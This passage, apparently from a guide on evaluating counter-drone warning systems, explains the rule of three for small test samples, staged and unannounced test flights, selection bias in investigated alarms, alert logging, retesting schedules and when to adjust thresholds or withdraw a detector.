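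Leaves can hide a drone from a camera that would detect it in winter, and a low sun can blind the camera at certain hours. Neighbouring sensors can also interfere with one another. The project's simulations did not cover all these conditions, since they included neither weather nor radio interference.

Accuracy on stored recordings also does not indicate how many false alarms to expect each day, because that depends on how many birds pass the site. It does not indicate whether a tired operator will believe the hundredth alarm, either.

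### Sixty flights without a miss

Real intrusions are too rare to test a system quickly. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe, and only 5% of the reports indicated that a detection system was operating. That leaves roughly ten cases across different systems and countries.

Suppose that a warning centre stages 60 flights and detects every drone. The miss rate could still be about 5%. If it were exactly 5%, the chance of detecting 60 drones in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper limit for the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about:

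3 ÷ *n*

The centre would need about 300 flights without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%. One miss in 60 flights raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to about 8%.

The same rule applies to false alarms, with hours in place of flights. An eight-hour demonstration without a false alarm is consistent with a rate of up to 3 ÷ 8 false alarms an hour, or nine a day.

The trials need to be independent. Sixty flights by one drone along one route on a calm afternoon are closer to a single trial repeated 60 times. The FAA's 14,772 flights used 42 drones. Even if all 42 were of different types and a system detected every one, it could still miss about 7% of types. That estimate holds only if the testers picked their drones at random from everything an intruder might fly. A limited budget is usually better spent on more kinds of drone, weather and route than on repeating the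 same flight.

### Staged intrusions

When testers stage a drone flight, they know about every miss, which they can't with real intrusions. They can also trace reports of the drone up to the minister's briefing and check whether the words "possibly a drone" are still there. Planting errors in a simulator trains operators, but only an outdoor flight also tests the sensors.

Test results are misleading if operators know a drone is coming. Suppose the radar flags 95% of drones, and operators follow up 95% of alarms on an announced test day but only 60% on an ordinary night. The centre would respond to 90% of drones in the test but only 57% on an ordinary night. In the COURAGEOUS trials, police units flew some "blind" free flights as well as scripted ones, but the companies still knew that drones would appear at some point.

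One remedy is to spread unannounced flights over many months. At one a week, 60 flights take about 14 months. But in quiet airspace with only five real intrusions a year, 52 staged ones would make up 91% of the drones that operators detect. An operator who notices this may treat an armed drone as an exercise, the reverse of NORAD's mistake in November 1979, when staff took a simulated attack for a real one. The rules should require operators to treat every drone as real until a test controller tells them otherwise.

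The test controller must know the schedule, sit beside anyone who can order a shot, and be able to stop the test at once. Air traffic control must also know about the flight. Alerts to residents should go only to test phones, and decisions to fire should be made in a simulator. These precautions make the test slightly less realistic, but a surprise test with live missiles could end with an aircraft being shot down.

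### When only the investigated alarms count

A warning centre's own records can give badly wrong error rates, because people investigate some alarms and not others. In this invented example, a centre receives 1,000 alarms in a season and has enough jets and cameras to follow up the 200 strongest:

| Alarms | Drones | Harmless objects | Share that are drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed up | 80 | 120 | 40% |
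| Not followed up | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The centre knows only the first row. If it scores only those alarms, it will conclude that 40% of its alarms are real, four times the true share. If it counts all the unresolved alarms as false, it will get 8%, which is too low. From its records alone, it can conclude only that the share is between 8% and 88%, depending on what the other 800 objects were.

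The recorded miss rate is even less accurate. Suppose another 25 drones raised no alarm, so the true miss rate is 25 out of 125, or 20%. The centre has confirmed 80 drones, all of which raised an alarm, so the miss rate in its records is zero. NORAD's records left out the earlier Chinese balloons in the same way.

Checking a random sample of the weaker alarms corrects much of the first error. If the centre follows up 80 of the 800, it will find about two drones, which suggests about 20 in the whole group. It could easily find one or four by chance, so the estimate is rough, but it is far better than ignoring the group.

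Random checks work less well for misses. If the system raised no alert for 99,000 tracks, a check of 1,000 of them would probably find none of the 25 missed drones. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with almost 300 missed drones. Random checks can reveal more common problems, such as balloons labelled as birds, but the centre needs staged flights to measure its miss rate.

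How a case ends can also distort the figures. Crashed drones are easier to confirm than flocks of birds because they leave wreckage, while birds leave nothing. Drones that fly on across the next border tend to stay unresolved. If investigators use the classifier's label to settle doubtful cases, they are comparing the classifier with itself.

### The alert log

For each alert, the centre should record:

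- the raw sensor data, sensor health and weather
- the software version, threshold and assumed base rate
- every probability the system gave, with its time
- the exact report that each person saw, and when they opened it
- the operator's own judgement, if the operator gave one before seeing the system's
- what people decided and did, and when
- whether the object was live or staged, added only after the decision if the test was unannounced
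- what the object turned out to be, who established this and from what evidence, or "unresolved".

Software can record nearly all of this automatically. It should add corrections as new entries and keep the old ones, so that investigators can reconstruct what an officer knew at the time. The log should also include events that triggered no alert, such as a resident's call about a drone or wreckage found in a field, because otherwise it would contain none of the intrusions the system missed.

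Raw data take up a lot of storage, but they let engineers run old events through new software. A centre that can't keep everything should keep the data for every alert, every known miss and a random sample of tracks that raised no alert.

### When to test again

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every day | Sensor faults, and alignment against an aircraft on a known route |
| Every month | False alarms per day, and stated probabilities against outcomes |
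| Every season | Staged flights, since leaves, bird migration and weather have changed |
| Before a software update goes live | Old recordings, including all known misses, then a few staged flights |
| When an opponent changes drones or tactics | Staged flights that copy the new drone or route |

These intervals are a starting point. A centre with five alarms a month has too few to check its calibration monthly and would have to pool a year's data. A centre on a busy migration route may need to check false alarms every night.

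The centre should test an update even if it fixes an obvious fault, because a change that stops false alarms from geese may also stop the system from reporting slow drones. For the first few weeks, the centre can run the new version alongside the old one and investigate any tracks that the two report differently.

### A new threshold or withdrawal

A detector can make more errors of one kind without having become worse. Suppose the border radar's hit rate drops from 95% to 81% after an update, while false alarms fall from 100 a day to 10. The radar has only moved along its old curve of hits against false alarms, as if someone had raised the threshold, and lowering the threshold will restore the earlier performance.

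If the hit rate drops to 81% and there are still 100 false alarms a day, the detector has become worse at telling drones from other objects. Lowering the threshold to get back to 95% would produce about 600 false alarms a day, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. The centre should instead return to the old software or find the fault.

The threshold should change if the base rate changes or if people reassess the harm from missed intrusions and false alarms. If the system still ranks objects well, but only 10% of the objects it rates as 30% likely to be intrusions are intrusions, engineers should recalibrate the probabilities without changing the detector.

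It makes sense to set the limits for withdrawal before the tests, when nobody has a result to defend. If the centre accepts a miss rate of 5%, it should expect about three misses in 60 staged flights. A system that met the standard would miss seven or more in only about 3% of such tests, so seven misses are a good reason to take it out of use until somebody has explained them. Some findings should lead to withdrawal after a single case, such as test data shown as live or a failed sensor shown as healthy. The centre should also withdraw the classifier's advice if officers' decisions have worse consequences with it than without it.

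If the centre withdraws the classifier, it can keep the radar on and display the tracks without labels or probabilities, move people to the extra checking, and tell commanders that identification will take longer. If the radar itself has failed, the screen should mark its area as "not covered" so that nobody mistakes missing data for an empty sky.
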